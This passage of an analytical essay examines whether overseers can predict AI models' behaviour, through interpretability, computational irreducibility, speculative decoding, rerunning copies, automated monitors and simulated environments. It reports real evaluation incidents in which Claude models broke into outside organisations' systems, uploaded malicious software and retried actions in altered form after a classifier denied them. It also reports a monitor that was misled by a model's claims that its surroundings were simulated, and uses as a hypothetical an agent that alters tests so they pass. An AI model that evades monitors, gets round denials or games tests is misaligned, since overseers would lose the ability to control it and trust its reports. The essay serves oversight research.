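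People who work with the weights every day also say they understand little about how models work. Anthropic can run its own models whenever it likes, yet its co-founder Jack Clark (2025) wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that something "fiendishly complex" happens inside AI systems that people can neither fully explain nor predict. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls working out how models operate "a task of overriding importance". In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, Rob Wiblin says that people do not know much about how AIs think or why they act as they do, although interpretability research has grown in five years from a handful of researchers to hundreds. These statements are consistent with the claim that a developer can learn a model's output by running it. Clark's makes most sense as a comment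 on behaviour that no one has yet seen.

On 8 July 2025, Grok 3, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, Yudkowsky and Soares raise the possibility that its developers were trying to change Grok in some other way and could not predict the effect. xAI had the weights and could have run the altered system on as many posts as it wanted before the public saw it, but this would have exposed the problem only if the test posts had included the kind that triggered it.

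Interpretability research has had some success explaining particular errors. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a late 2024 demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab. Its researchers asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it answered 9.11. They looked at which parts of the model were most active, especially on the word "bigger", and found some that usually responded to dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

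Anyone who ran the model on this question could have seen that its answer was wrong. The explanation also gives a reason to suspect that the model will make the same mistake with other pairs of numbers that look like dates or verses, even before anyone tries them. Those pairs still need testing, because the model may handle them differently. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but observed that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line computer program.

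Researchers disagree about how far this kind of work can go. In *On optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the answer, rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box. In *Intentional design*, it proposes using such tools during training to shape what a model learns from each piece of data, while working with gradient descent instead of against it. This would combine the access Pope and Belrose emphasised with the understanding their critics said was missing.

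AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues the opposite. It compares AI models to other complex systems, in which many weakly connected parts together produce behaviour that a few of them would not. Few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour by measuring what each neuron contributed, and by this argument researchers should not expect to explain a model that way either. If that is right, overseers will have to learn about models more as psychologists learn about people, by studying their behaviour, though overseers can also copy a model and rerun it exactly.

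Someone who completely understood the parts of a model might still have to run it to learn what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue as their example of a program that people did understand, because its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. They could say roughly how changing a number would change the program's play, but they still had to run it to learn its next move in a difficult position.

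## Computational irreducibility: when there is no shortcut to running a program

Deep Blue's engineers had to run their program to learn its next move, but many programs have a shortcut that gives the result with much less work. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut, so the fastest way to compute its later states is to go through its steps.

### Two automata worked out by hand

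An elementary cellular automaton consists of a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), and a rule for colouring the next row. A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Rule 30 is only a little more complicated. If the left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If the left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. From a single black cell on a white background, the first five steps are:

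| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 10100000101 | 11011110111 |

For example, rule 30 makes the middle cell black at step 3 because, in the row above (11001), the middle cell is white, its left neighbour is black and its right neighbour is white.

For rule 90, a formula gives the colour of any cell without running the rule. A cell is black when exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. Odd numbers in Pascal's triangle follow the same pattern, since each number is the sum of the two above it, and a sum is odd when exactly one of the two is odd. Started from a single black cell, rule 90 therefore draws Pascal's triangle with odd numbers in black and even numbers in white. If every second cell of row $n$ is numbered from the left edge, starting with $k =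 0$, cell $k$ is black exactly when the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{k}$ is odd. Édouard Lucas proved in the 19th century a theorem which implies that this happens when $n$ has a 1 in every binary place where $k$ has one. A million in binary is 11110100001001000000, with a 1 in the 64s place and a 0 in the units place. At the millionth step, cell 64 is therefore black, and cell 65 is white because 65 has a 1 in the units place. Running the rule that far would take about a trillion cell updates.

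Nobody has found anything similar for rule 30. Its centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and continues to look random. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered prizes for answers to three questions about this column, including whether finding its $n$th cell always takes effort at least proportional to $n$. Running the rule takes on the order of $n^2$ updates, so any method that beat $n^2$ would be progress, according to *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026). That paper gives a way to evaluate cells from a special representation of the pattern, but someone has to compute the representation first, and the paper sets no lower limit on the effort needed to find a centre cell.

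Two other papers from September 2026 rule out some simple possibilities. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* shows that no finite pattern of black cells produces a column that stays one colour. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* considers machines that read the binary digits of $n$ one at a time, from the right, and then output the colour of the $n$th centre cell. For rule 90, a machine that compares the digits of $n$ and $k$ in this way only has to remember whether it has found a mismatch. For rule 30's centre column, the paper uses the first 131,072 cells to prove that such a machine would need at least 8,191 internal states. Another kind of shortcut could still exist.

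### Why the simple definition fails

In the 1980s, Wolfram conjectured that most complicated processes of this kind have no shortcut, so the only way to reach the $n$th state is to go through all the earlier ones. The idea is easy to grasp but hard to define. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) works through several definitions that fail.

Suppose the definition of irreducibility requires every method to pass through exactly the same states as the automaton. A programmer could run rule 30 with black and white swapped in every row, then swap the colours back at the end. This program never produces any of the automaton's own intermediate rows, but it isn't a shortcut because it saves no work.

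A definition based only on speed needs a standard for what counts as faster. A new computer runs the same program faster than an old one. Even on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, a programmer can cut the running time to almost any fraction by redesigning the machine to handle more symbols at once. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore compare how running times grow with $n$ and ignore constant factors. They also must require a program that works for every $n$, because the fastest program for one particular $n$ prints the answer without computing it.

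They considered measuring the states themselves instead, by the length of the shortest program that produces each one, or by how long that program takes to run. Both measures fail when a process outputs a single yes or no, such as the colour of rule 30's centre cell, because a short program can print either answer quickly, however much work it takes to find out which answer is correct.

### The formal definition

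Here $f(n)$ is the state after $n$ steps. An enumerating program computes and writes down $f(1), f(2), \dots, f(n)$ in turn. Zwirn and Delahaye call a program an approximation of an enumerating program if it produces a series of results $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$, in order, from which a fixed conversion program can quickly recover $f(1), f(2), \dots, f(n)$. The function $f$ is computationally irreducible if every program that computes $f(n)$ for all $n$ is such an approximation, meaning that it has to pass through something close to each earlier state.

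"Quickly" needs a limit, or the conversion program could do the whole computation itself. The original paper required each conversion to take much less than the average time per step. The version in *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) allows a conversion to take about as long as one step, up to a constant factor. Under that version, the program with swapped colours is an approximation, since recolouring a row takes about as long as computing one.

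It follows from this definition that no program can compute an irreducible process significantly faster than simulating it. Let $t(n)$ be the time that some program takes to compute $f(n)$, and let $T(n)$ be the time that the fastest enumerating program takes. Change the first program so that whenever it produces one of the results $r_i$, it pauses, converts the result into $f(i)$, writes that down and carries on. There are $n$ pauses, and each takes at most $c\,t(n)/n$ for some constant $c$. The changed program is now an enumerating program, so it cannot be faster than the fastest one:

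$$T(n) \le t(n) + n \cdot \frac{c\,t(n)}{n} = (1+c)\,t(n)$$

The original program therefore took at least $T(n)/(1+c)$, and it can beat step-by-step simulation only by a constant factor.

### What mathematicians have proved

This theorem describes what would follow if a process were irreducible. According to Zwirn, nobody has proved that any function meets the definition. Rule 30, rule 110 and several others are only candidates.

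People can easily think a computation is irreducible when they just haven't found the shortcut. In 2011, Zwirn and Delahaye listed the powers of 2, written in base 10, among their candidates for irreducibility. But you can reach $2^{1000}$ by squaring $2^{500}$, without computing the 499 powers in between, and Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, makes the same point about powers of 3. The 2011 list also included the $n$th prime number, although mathematicians have methods for finding it without listing all the earlier primes. The way a problem is written can also hide a shortcut. Zwirn cites work by Reisinger and colleagues, who rewrote a game with a simple solution in an equivalent form that appears irreducible.

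However, mathematicians have proved that some problems unavoidably take a long time. According to the time hierarchy theorem, a computer with somewhat more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less. For example, a program can solve some problems in time proportional to $n^2 \log^2 n$, where $n$ is the length of the input, that no program can solve in time proportional to $n^2$.

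The proof constructs such a problem using a program D. D takes the text of another program as input, runs that program on that text for a limited number of steps and, if it finishes with a yes or no, gives the opposite answer. Any program that always finishes within the limit therefore gives a different answer from D when the input is its own text. D needs only a little more time than the limit, to count the steps and carry out the other program's instructions.

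Krumm and Müller (2021) explain in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* how the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this reasoning to decisions. Any general method for predicting what a decision-maker will choose within a given time must, for some decisions, take longer than that time. This result concerns methods that work on every possible decision-maker, so it does not show whether there is a shortcut for predicting a particular language model.

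Rule 110 is an intermediate case. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation if given a suitable starting row. It follows that no algorithm can answer every question about what rule 110 will eventually do from every starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, also treat universality as proof that rule 110 is irreducible. But the formal definition of irreducibility requires every method of computing a later row to pass through something close to each earlier row, and universality does not show this. Rule 110 may also be easy to predict from many starting rows.

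Another difficulty is that some problems have no fastest program. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that every program for such a problem has a much faster alternative. Zwirn replies that mathematicians constructed these problems to prove the theorem, and that most experts doubt that any natural problem is like this. His definition covers only functions that have a fastest program, ignoring constant factors. This restriction seems reasonable, but it is another assumption to check before calling a particular process irreducible.

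### Predictable patterns in unpredictable cells

Even if a process has no shortcut to its exact state, there may be one to something less detailed. Astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for similar simplifications in cellular automata. Their method, called coarse-graining, divides the row into blocks of $N$ cells and replaces each block with a single summary cell. The summary is useful if it has a rule of its own:

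$$P(A^N(x)) = B(P(x))$$

Here $x$ is a row, $A^N$ runs the original automaton for $N$ steps, $P$ summarises the blocks and $B$ is the simpler rule for the summary. The equation means that summarising the row and then applying $B$ once gives the same result as running the original for $N$ steps and then summarising. It must hold exactly for every starting row.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. If its cells are grouped in threes, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Solid black regions therefore shrink from both ends at a constant speed. A solid stretch of 300 black cells, or 100 blocks, loses two blocks every three steps and disappears after 150 steps. You can work this out without computing the disordered cells around it.

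The summary leaves out details that affect the automaton. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld altered a small part of rule 146's starting row and found that the difference spread without limit. But if the alteration doesn't change the summary of the starting row, the summary of every third row after it also stays the same, even though the individual cells can differ greatly.

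Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, including some of every degree of complexity. They failed with rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the 12 versions of these with left and right or black and white swapped. They suspected that they had only lacked the computing power to try larger blocks. Song and Grochow's *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) describes a faster search that covered all blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. The search found 56 new links between rules, but still none for those 16. Hudcová and Mikolov's *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2021) examines the related question of whether one rule can simulate another when a block of its cells stands for each cell of the other. With blocks of two to 11 cells, only rules 30 and 45 and their mirrored and colour-swapped versions could not simulate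 any elementary rule.

The figure of 240 makes prediction sound easier than it is, because some of these summaries contain very little information. One of those for rule 110 records only whether the pattern 01010 is present, and after the first step it never is, whatever the starting row. This fact describes little of the automaton's behaviour, but it is easy to check. Five cells depend only on seven cells in the row before, so trying all 128 combinations is enough to show that none produces 01010.

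An overseer might want this kind of fact. For example, if the software around a model gives it no way to send email, directly or through another program, no text the model writes will send an email, and the overseer can establish this without running the model. Vingean confidence about outcomes is also about a broad feature of a run whose details are unknown, but it rests on beliefs about the agent's goals and abilities instead of an exact equation.

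So a system's important properties may or may not be predictable when its details are irreducible. Coarse-graining works for the properties that happen to follow a simple rule of their own, and an overseer cannot choose which ones do. An agent's success at its task may depend on general features of the run, but whether it deletes the wrong folder may depend on a single character.

### Reproducing the process itself

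Irreducibility is about speed, whereas Krumm and Müller ask whether a predictor with unlimited time could get the right answer by a method unrelated to the process it predicts. In their example, a cook called John chooses an omelette with maple syrup because he remembers his late Canadian wife. A computer scans John and his flat the night before, then works out his choice inside a locked safe. One can ask whether the computation contained anything corresponding to John's memory of his wife, regardless of whether it finished before breakfast.

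Krumm and Müller conjecture that processes usually have "computational sourcehood", meaning that a predictor can typically reproduce their outputs only by representing all the relevant parts of the process, step by step, however long the predictor takes. Sourcehood would rule out a slow method that worked quite differently, which irreducibility would allow as long as the method passed close to each successive state. They expect exceptions, such as programs with obvious inefficiencies that a predictor can skip, and they could not settle the conjecture or find a fully satisfactory formal statement of it.

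If the conjecture is true of capable AI models, it strengthens the argument about Deep Blue, because any method that predicted all of Deep Blue's moves would normally contain its search in some form. An overseer who runs a copy of a model already reproduces the whole process, so the conjecture matters mainly to someone hoping to find a perfect predictor that is simpler or safer than the model.

### How this applies to language models

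The formal definition does not strictly apply to a language model with a limited context, because it concerns what happens as $n$ grows without bound. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a table could list its scores for all of them, though no one could ever build it. The practical question is whether a computation with substantially fewer steps gives the same output.

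To produce one token, a model passes its input once through a fixed number of layers, which takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every weight in use. A model that uses 100 billion weights therefore performs about 200 billion operations per token, plus an amount that grows with the length of the context. For a given context length, an easy token such as a comma takes as much computation as a difficult one, such as the digit that determines the result of a calculation.

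A long piece of reasoning also takes time to generate. The model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once because they already exist, but it must generate new tokens one at a time because each depends on the one before it. At 100 tokens a second, 50,000 tokens of reasoning take more than eight minutes. With a thousand times as many chips, an overseer could run a thousand copies side by side, but each would still take about as long.

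The overseer can sometimes predict the model's answer without predicting its reasoning. Suppose someone asks a model for the colour of rule 30's centre cell at step 1,000, and the model works through the rows in writing. An overseer who expects the model to be right can get the colour from an ordinary program in a fraction of a second. This works because the question has a correct answer that the overseer can find independently. This method would not show which of two ways of repairing a program the model would choose.

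Speculative decoding is the most widespread shortcut for predicting a model's tokens. Research groups at Google and DeepMind introduced it in 2022 and 2023 to make large models respond faster. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, perhaps five. The large model then processes all the predicted tokens at once, as it would a prompt, and computes its own probabilities at each position. The software accepts or rejects the predicted tokens in order. If it rejects one, it draws a replacement for that token and discards the ones after it, and the small model continues from there.

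The rule for accepting guesses keeps the large model's probabilities exactly as they were. Let $q$ be the small model's probability for the token it guessed and $p$ the large model's probability for that token. The software accepts the guess with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. Suppose there are two possible tokens, A and B, to which the large model gives 73% and 27% and the small model 60% and 40%. The software always accepts A. It accepts B with probability 27/40, so B appears 27% of the time, and in the remaining 13% of cases the software substitutes A, which brings A's total to 73%. The overall chance of accepting a guess is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each token:

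$$\alpha = \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$$

Here that is 60% + 27% = 87%. If $\alpha$ were 80% at every position, five guesses would yield an average of about 3.7 tokens per run of the large model, including the one that model adds.

Speculative decoding saves time but not arithmetic, because the large model still processes every token in the final text, as well as the rejected guesses. Someone who needs the exact output therefore still has to run the large model, though it finishes sooner. Running the small model alone is a shortcut, but without corrections its output soon diverges from the large model's. If each guess independently has an 80% chance of being accepted, the chance that ten in a row are accepted is only 11%. Similarly, a weak chess player who can guess most of Deep Blue's moves is unlikely to guess a long run of them correctly.

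The small model misses one token in five, which might not matter if those tokens are unimportant. Many are, such as those that separated "Queens, New York" from "New York City" in the answers about Richard Feynman, where a small model could guess wrong without misleading anyone. Much of the text it guesses correctly is also unimportant, such as the ends of long words, closing brackets and names that have already appeared.

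But a small model is also likely to fail where the large model uses an ability the small one lacks, for example at the step in a proof that introduces a new approach. Once that step is in the text, the small model may predict the next several lines well, because they follow from it. It can therefore predict a high proportion of the tokens correctly even though it would never have produced the proof itself.

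The acceptance rate can also be high when the two models differ in a way that matters. Suppose the agent that repairs the date module in 93% of runs and alters the test in the other 7% makes that choice in a single token of a file name. If the small model gives these options 99% and 1%, the software will accept its guess 94% of the time, above the 80% assumed for an average token. Yet the small model has underestimated the rate of cheating by a factor of seven. To learn how far to trust the small model about such choices, an overseer has to run the large model at the same points and compare the probabilities.

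## Equal compute: who can run whom, and when

Rerunning the large model at every choice that matters takes computing power, and an overseer may have far less or far more than the deployed model uses. The overseer has equal compute if they can run the model with as much computing power as it uses in deployment.

### Copies per real run

Suppose a company's model carries out a million tasks a day, and running a copy on a task takes as much compute as the original run. With equal compute, the overseer can run one copy for every real task. With a hundredth of the model's compute, the overseer can run 10,000 copies a day, and with a thousand times the model's compute, a billion.

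An overseer with a hundredth of the computing power can either rerun one task in 100 or run each of ten tasks 1,000 times and ignore the rest. They could do more runs by using a smaller model or giving the copy less time to reason, but then they would be testing a different policy.

With equal compute, the overseer can repeat every task once. A copy with the same input, random draws and numerical settings as the original takes the same actions. A copy with fresh draws provides one more sample, which may mislead the overseer. If the bug-fixing agent alters the test in 7% of runs, and the original has just done so, a fresh copy has a 93% chance of making an honest repair.

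In a thousand runs of that task, the model would alter the test about 70 times, and the overseer could usually estimate the rate to within 1.6 percentage points. Measuring much rarer behaviour would take many more runs. The overseer could also use some of the runs to try variations, such as rewording the request.

The computing power an overseer has for each real run changes over a model's life. Before release there are no real runs, so the company can use all its chips for tests. After release, it also needs those chips to serve customers, and equal compute for a popular model may take as many chips as serving all its users.

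### Starting the copy first

Running extra copies of a model does not produce the answer sooner, because each copy takes about as long as the original. A copy can therefore reveal an action in advance only if it gets the input early enough.

Suppose an agent receives a request at 9:00, works for an hour without needing further information, and then issues a command that permanently changes a company's customer database. The overseer needs half an hour to read the command and decide whether it is safe. They could arrange the work in several ways:

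| Arrangement | Overseer sees the command | Command takes effect | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the copy and the original together | 10:00 | 10:00 | Two runs |
| Run the copy, review its command, then start the original | 10:00 | 11:30 | Two runs |
| Run only the original and hold its command for review | 10:00 | 10:30 | One run |
| Start both together, with the copy on chips ten times as fast | 9:06 | 10:00 | Two runs |
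| Guess the request and run copies the evening before | The evening before | 10:00 | One run, plus one for each guess |

Only the second arrangement gives any warning, and the overseer sees the command no earlier than if they had run the original and held its command for review. Delaying the original until a copy has finished therefore amounts to reviewing a proposed action before it takes effect, except that it takes an hour longer and uses twice the computing. Holding the original's command is also safer, because the overseer approves the command that the software will execute. In the second arrangement, the approval is worthless if the original doesn't repeat what the copy did.

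A copy run on faster chips would give advance notice of what the original will do. But a different type of chip may round numbers differently, so the copy and the original could diverge during an hour's work.

Guessing the input works well for routine jobs, such as a report that the agent writes from the same files every month, but not when the environment keeps replying. The bug-fixing agent received five replies during its six steps. If the overseer guessed ten plausible versions of each reply, they would need 100,000 copies to cover every combination, and the real file might still contain something they had not thought of.

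AI companies already hold some actions for review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden) that checks for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An automatic check like this is fast enough to apply to every action, whereas a person who spent half an hour on each of 200 actions would need 100 hours.

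While a command is on hold, the overseer can still run copies of the agent from the moment before it wrote the command and see how often they issue the same one. The overseer can also do this long after the event. One of Anthropic's research models broke off an attack on a real company during a test. When Anthropic replayed the model from that moment, with another model making up the tools' replies, the research model broke off the attack in only about 5.5% of runs.

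In the thought experiment about the cook, Krumm and Müller get the whole input early because they know the cook will stay in all night. Their question about free will does not depend on when the computer finishes, but an overseer who gets the answer after breakfast is too late to prevent what happened.

### An agent that learns the forecast

Even a forecast that arrives in time can fail if the agent sees it. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts what people will do with 99% accuracy. If Bob, a test subject, is told there is at least a 50% chance that he will do something, he doesn't do it. If he is told the chance is lower, he does. The machine is still 99% accurate about Bob as long as he hasn't seen its forecast. The researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its answer.

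Whatever the machine answers, Bob will try to make it wrong. Askell traces the contradiction to three assumptions:

- Prediction: some method correctly predicts the outcome of every process.
- Rebellion: some process, when it receives a forecast of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- Co-implementation: someone successfully runs the rebellious process with that method's forecast as its input.

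If the researchers keep the forecast from Bob, the third assumption is false. Bob is as rebellious as before, but he doesn't know which forecast to defy, so the machine can go on being right 99% of the time.

Askell is not satisfied with the reply that Bob and the machine might never communicate. The objection is fair if the question is whether one method could predict everything, because such a method would fail on the combination of Bob and the machine, even if nobody ever built it. An overseer only needs to know what one agent will do in a run where it does not see the forecast, and the overseer decides what goes into the agent's context.

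An overseer can also find out what the agent would do if it did see the forecast, by running copies with different forecasts in the context. Let $r(p)$ be the probability that the agent acts after someone tells it that it will act with probability $p$. An announced forecast is correct if

$$r(p) = p$$

For Bob, $r(p)$ is 1 when $p$ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so no forecast is correct. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, claimed that a person can defeat forecasts of probabilities as easily as forecasts of single choices. In Scriven's example, a person told that they will choose a certain way $r$% of the time does so $(100-r)$% of the time instead. But a forecast of 50% would then be correct. An agent can defeat every announced probability only if its response jumps at some point, as Bob's does.

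Withholding the forecast also means withholding clues to it. In another of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, takes more care and proves the agent wrong. AI agents get similar clues. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier can deny an action before it executes, and the coding agent then sees the refusal and the reason. In a small number of replays by Anthropic, the model Claude Mythos 5 often responded by trying a similar action in a slightly different way. An overseer would not have seen this response if every copy they ran lacked the refusal in its context.

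### Why a general forecast takes as long as the decision

Seth Lloyd proved that a general method of predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves. His proof relies on someone like Bob, who does the opposite of what the method predicts. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) also makes a stronger claim, that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance has to put in at least as much effort as the person making it. The proof does not show this for any particular person, and Lloyd's own experience is a counterexample. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time and feel that he might order anything, then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew that he would. Her shortcut is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out a shortcut that works for every person and every decision.

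An overseer may find shortcuts of this kind for predicting a model's habits. Running a copy of the model works even where it has no such habits, and takes only about as much computing as the model used to make the decision.

Lloyd also applies the argument to self-prediction. A decision-maker takes longer to predict its decision by simulating its own reasoning than to make the decision. Similarly, if an overseer asks a model what it would do at the end of an hour-long task and the model answers at once, it is guessing, because it would have to do the task to find out.

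### Two machines that simulate each other

An agent might be able to work out a forecast that nobody has told it. Scriven argued that no one can rationally predict the choice of a person who wants above all to prove forecasts wrong, has all the forecaster's information and can do the same calculations. Keeping the forecast secret would not help, because the person could work out any forecast the information supported and then act to make it false.

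The argument needs both sides to finish their calculations, as Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out. Suppose machine A tries to predict machine B by simulating it, while B does the same to A. A has to simulate B's simulation of A, which contains another simulation of B, and so on without end. If A takes $a$ steps in total, B takes $b$, and $x$ and $y$ are the steps each spends on anything besides simulating the other, then

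$$a = b + x \quad\text{and}\quad b = a + y$$

Together these give $a = a + x + y$, which is impossible if either machine does any work of its own, so at least one of them must fail to finish.

According to Lewis and Richardson, if the predictor then finishes and the other side does not, the other side never gets the forecast, so the predictor is right. If the predictor runs out of time, it has to guess. Either side could beat any particular opponent with enough extra computing power, but they cannot both have enough at once. The regress also depends on the prediction method, since two identical programs with identical inputs can each predict what the other will do without simulating anything.

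If the two machines have equal computing power and the same deadline, neither finishes. But an overseer with the weights can avoid the shared deadline by stopping the original and saving its state. They can also limit the agent to, say, 50,000 tokens of reasoning, which fixes $b$ whatever the overseer does. They then need only $b + x$ steps to run a copy to the end and read the result.

The agent cannot do this in return. It has no file containing the overseer, it cannot pause the overseer to give itself time to think, and each copy of the agent starts with no memory of earlier copies. If a copy and the original receive the same input, the agent cannot behave well in one and badly in the other, except by chance. Scriven noted that a person can always choose at random, which reduces a predictor's success rate to one in $n$ when there are $n$ options. But a language model's random draws come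 from the sampler, which the overseer controls.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies this one-sided arrangement. Only one player can read the other's program, and an amount is deducted from that player's payoff if it simulates the program. The paper suggests that simulation may help establish trust where cooperation depends on trust.

The overseer loses part of this advantage if a program decides whether to approve or block, because the agent might be able to run that program too. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider an automatic checker that must approve every change that improves an AI agent and reject all others. They construct a changed agent that runs the checker on itself, then performs badly if approved and well if rejected. Either verdict is wrong, so no checker can be right about every possible change.

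Moser and colleagues show that a checker can avoid this if it considers a limited number of candidates and judges only what each does within a fixed number of steps, because it can then run each one up to that limit. No candidate can reliably work out the verdict and reverse it before the limit, for the same reason that A and B cannot both finish. The guarantee covers only those steps. They also construct a series of changes that each improve the agent's score within the limit while making its true performance worse.

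### Running more than anyone can read

Computing power lets an overseer produce far more output than people can read. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported a search of 141,006 test runs for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet. The search found three incidents in which models broke into real organisations' computer systems, but it missed a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic noticed those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them.

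Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to review. A person who spent five minutes on each of these and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 380 years. Five minutes would also be far too short for the runs that mattered most, those in the four incidents, which each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

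Reading is much less of a problem for a model, which can process a finished transcript faster than another model wrote it. But the overseer then depends on the reader's judgement as well as on the behaviour of the model under review. If Claude wrongly flagged 1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have 92,000 false alarms to check. If it needed stronger evidence before flagging a transcript, it might miss an incident without anyone knowing.

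The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known four is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the search would have found any others. A search that detects only half of all incidents would find all four one time in 16. All four came from hacking exercises by the same outside company, so an incident of another kind might have been harder to detect. The result also depends on what counts as severe. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, which Anthropic considered significantly less serious.

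An automated monitor can also be misled by what the model under review has written. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor flagged about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

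Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not solve the problem. In another of the four incidents, the same monitor raised an alarm only because the model's reasoning described the harm it was doing. People make such mistakes too. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings about faulty training tasks.

An overseer who holds the weights of an automated grader can study it by running it on transcripts with known incidents, then editing those transcripts to see what changes its verdict. Anthropic could not check all its graders' verdicts by hand, and puts more trust in comparisons between experimental conditions than in any single rate. If a grader misses half of all harmful actions, true rates of 80% and 20% will be recorded as 40% and 10%, which still differ by a factor of four. The comparison fails if the grader misses a larger share of harmful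 actions in one condition than in the other, as may happen when the model under review gives more persuasive justifications in one of them.

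## Running the policy without the world it acts in

Anthropic's transcripts recorded finished runs, so they already contained the replies from tools and websites. An overseer who wants to know before release how a model will behave has no such record and must supply the replies some other way.

### How errors in the environment add up

As in the bug-fixing example, the probability $P(\tau)$ of a trajectory is the product of the policy's factors, which the overseer can compute, and the environment's factors $E$, one for each of its $n$ replies. In place of $E$ the overseer has to use an estimate, $\hat{E}$, which could come from a recording, an ordinary program or another AI model that makes up the replies. Let $\hat{P}$ be the probability of a trajectory in this simulated environment. If the overseer runs exactly the same policy, its factors cancel:

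$$\frac{\hat{P}(\tau)}{P(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\hat{E}(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}{E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}$$

All the error therefore comes from the environment, and it can grow with every reply.

A simple argument limits how fast it grows. Suppose that after any history and action, the simulator's probability for any set of possible replies is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Imagine a real run and a simulated run side by side, with the same random draws for the policy. As long as the two histories match, the policy takes the same action in both. A standard result in probability theory allows us to pair up the next two replies so that they differ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Each reply therefore adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the chance that the runs have separated, and after $n$ replies that chance is at most $n\varepsilon$. Runs that have not separated contain the same behaviour,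 so for any behaviour $B$,

$$|\hat{P}(B) - P(B)| \le n\varepsilon$$

If the simulator's error is 0.001 per step, the simulated probability of any behaviour after 100 steps is within 10 percentage points of the true one. If an agent alters tests in 7% of simulated runs, the true rate is between zero and 17%. After 1,000 steps the bound is 100 percentage points, which is uninformative because no two probabilities can differ by more. A slightly tighter bound, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, gives 63 points, which is hardly more useful. To guarantee an error of at most one point over 1,000 steps, the simulator's error per step must be at most one in 100,000.

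These figures describe the worst case, in which every wrong reply changes what the agent does next. Many wrong replies are harmless, such as a file listing that gives the wrong date for a file the agent never opens. The overseer can use the weights to find out which mistakes change the agent's behaviour, by altering a detail in a reply and rerunning the model from there. The overseer then learns how the agent responds to each version, but not which version the real environment would give.

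### Why the environment is hard to copy

An agent never sees many of the things that determine the replies it gets. Whether a command to delete a file succeeds may depend on permissions, on a colleague who has the file open or on a server that is briefly down. A forum post by OpenAI researchers, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, lists file systems, network services and the results of earlier tool calls among the things an agent's behaviour depends on. A saved folder of code captures only some of these things.

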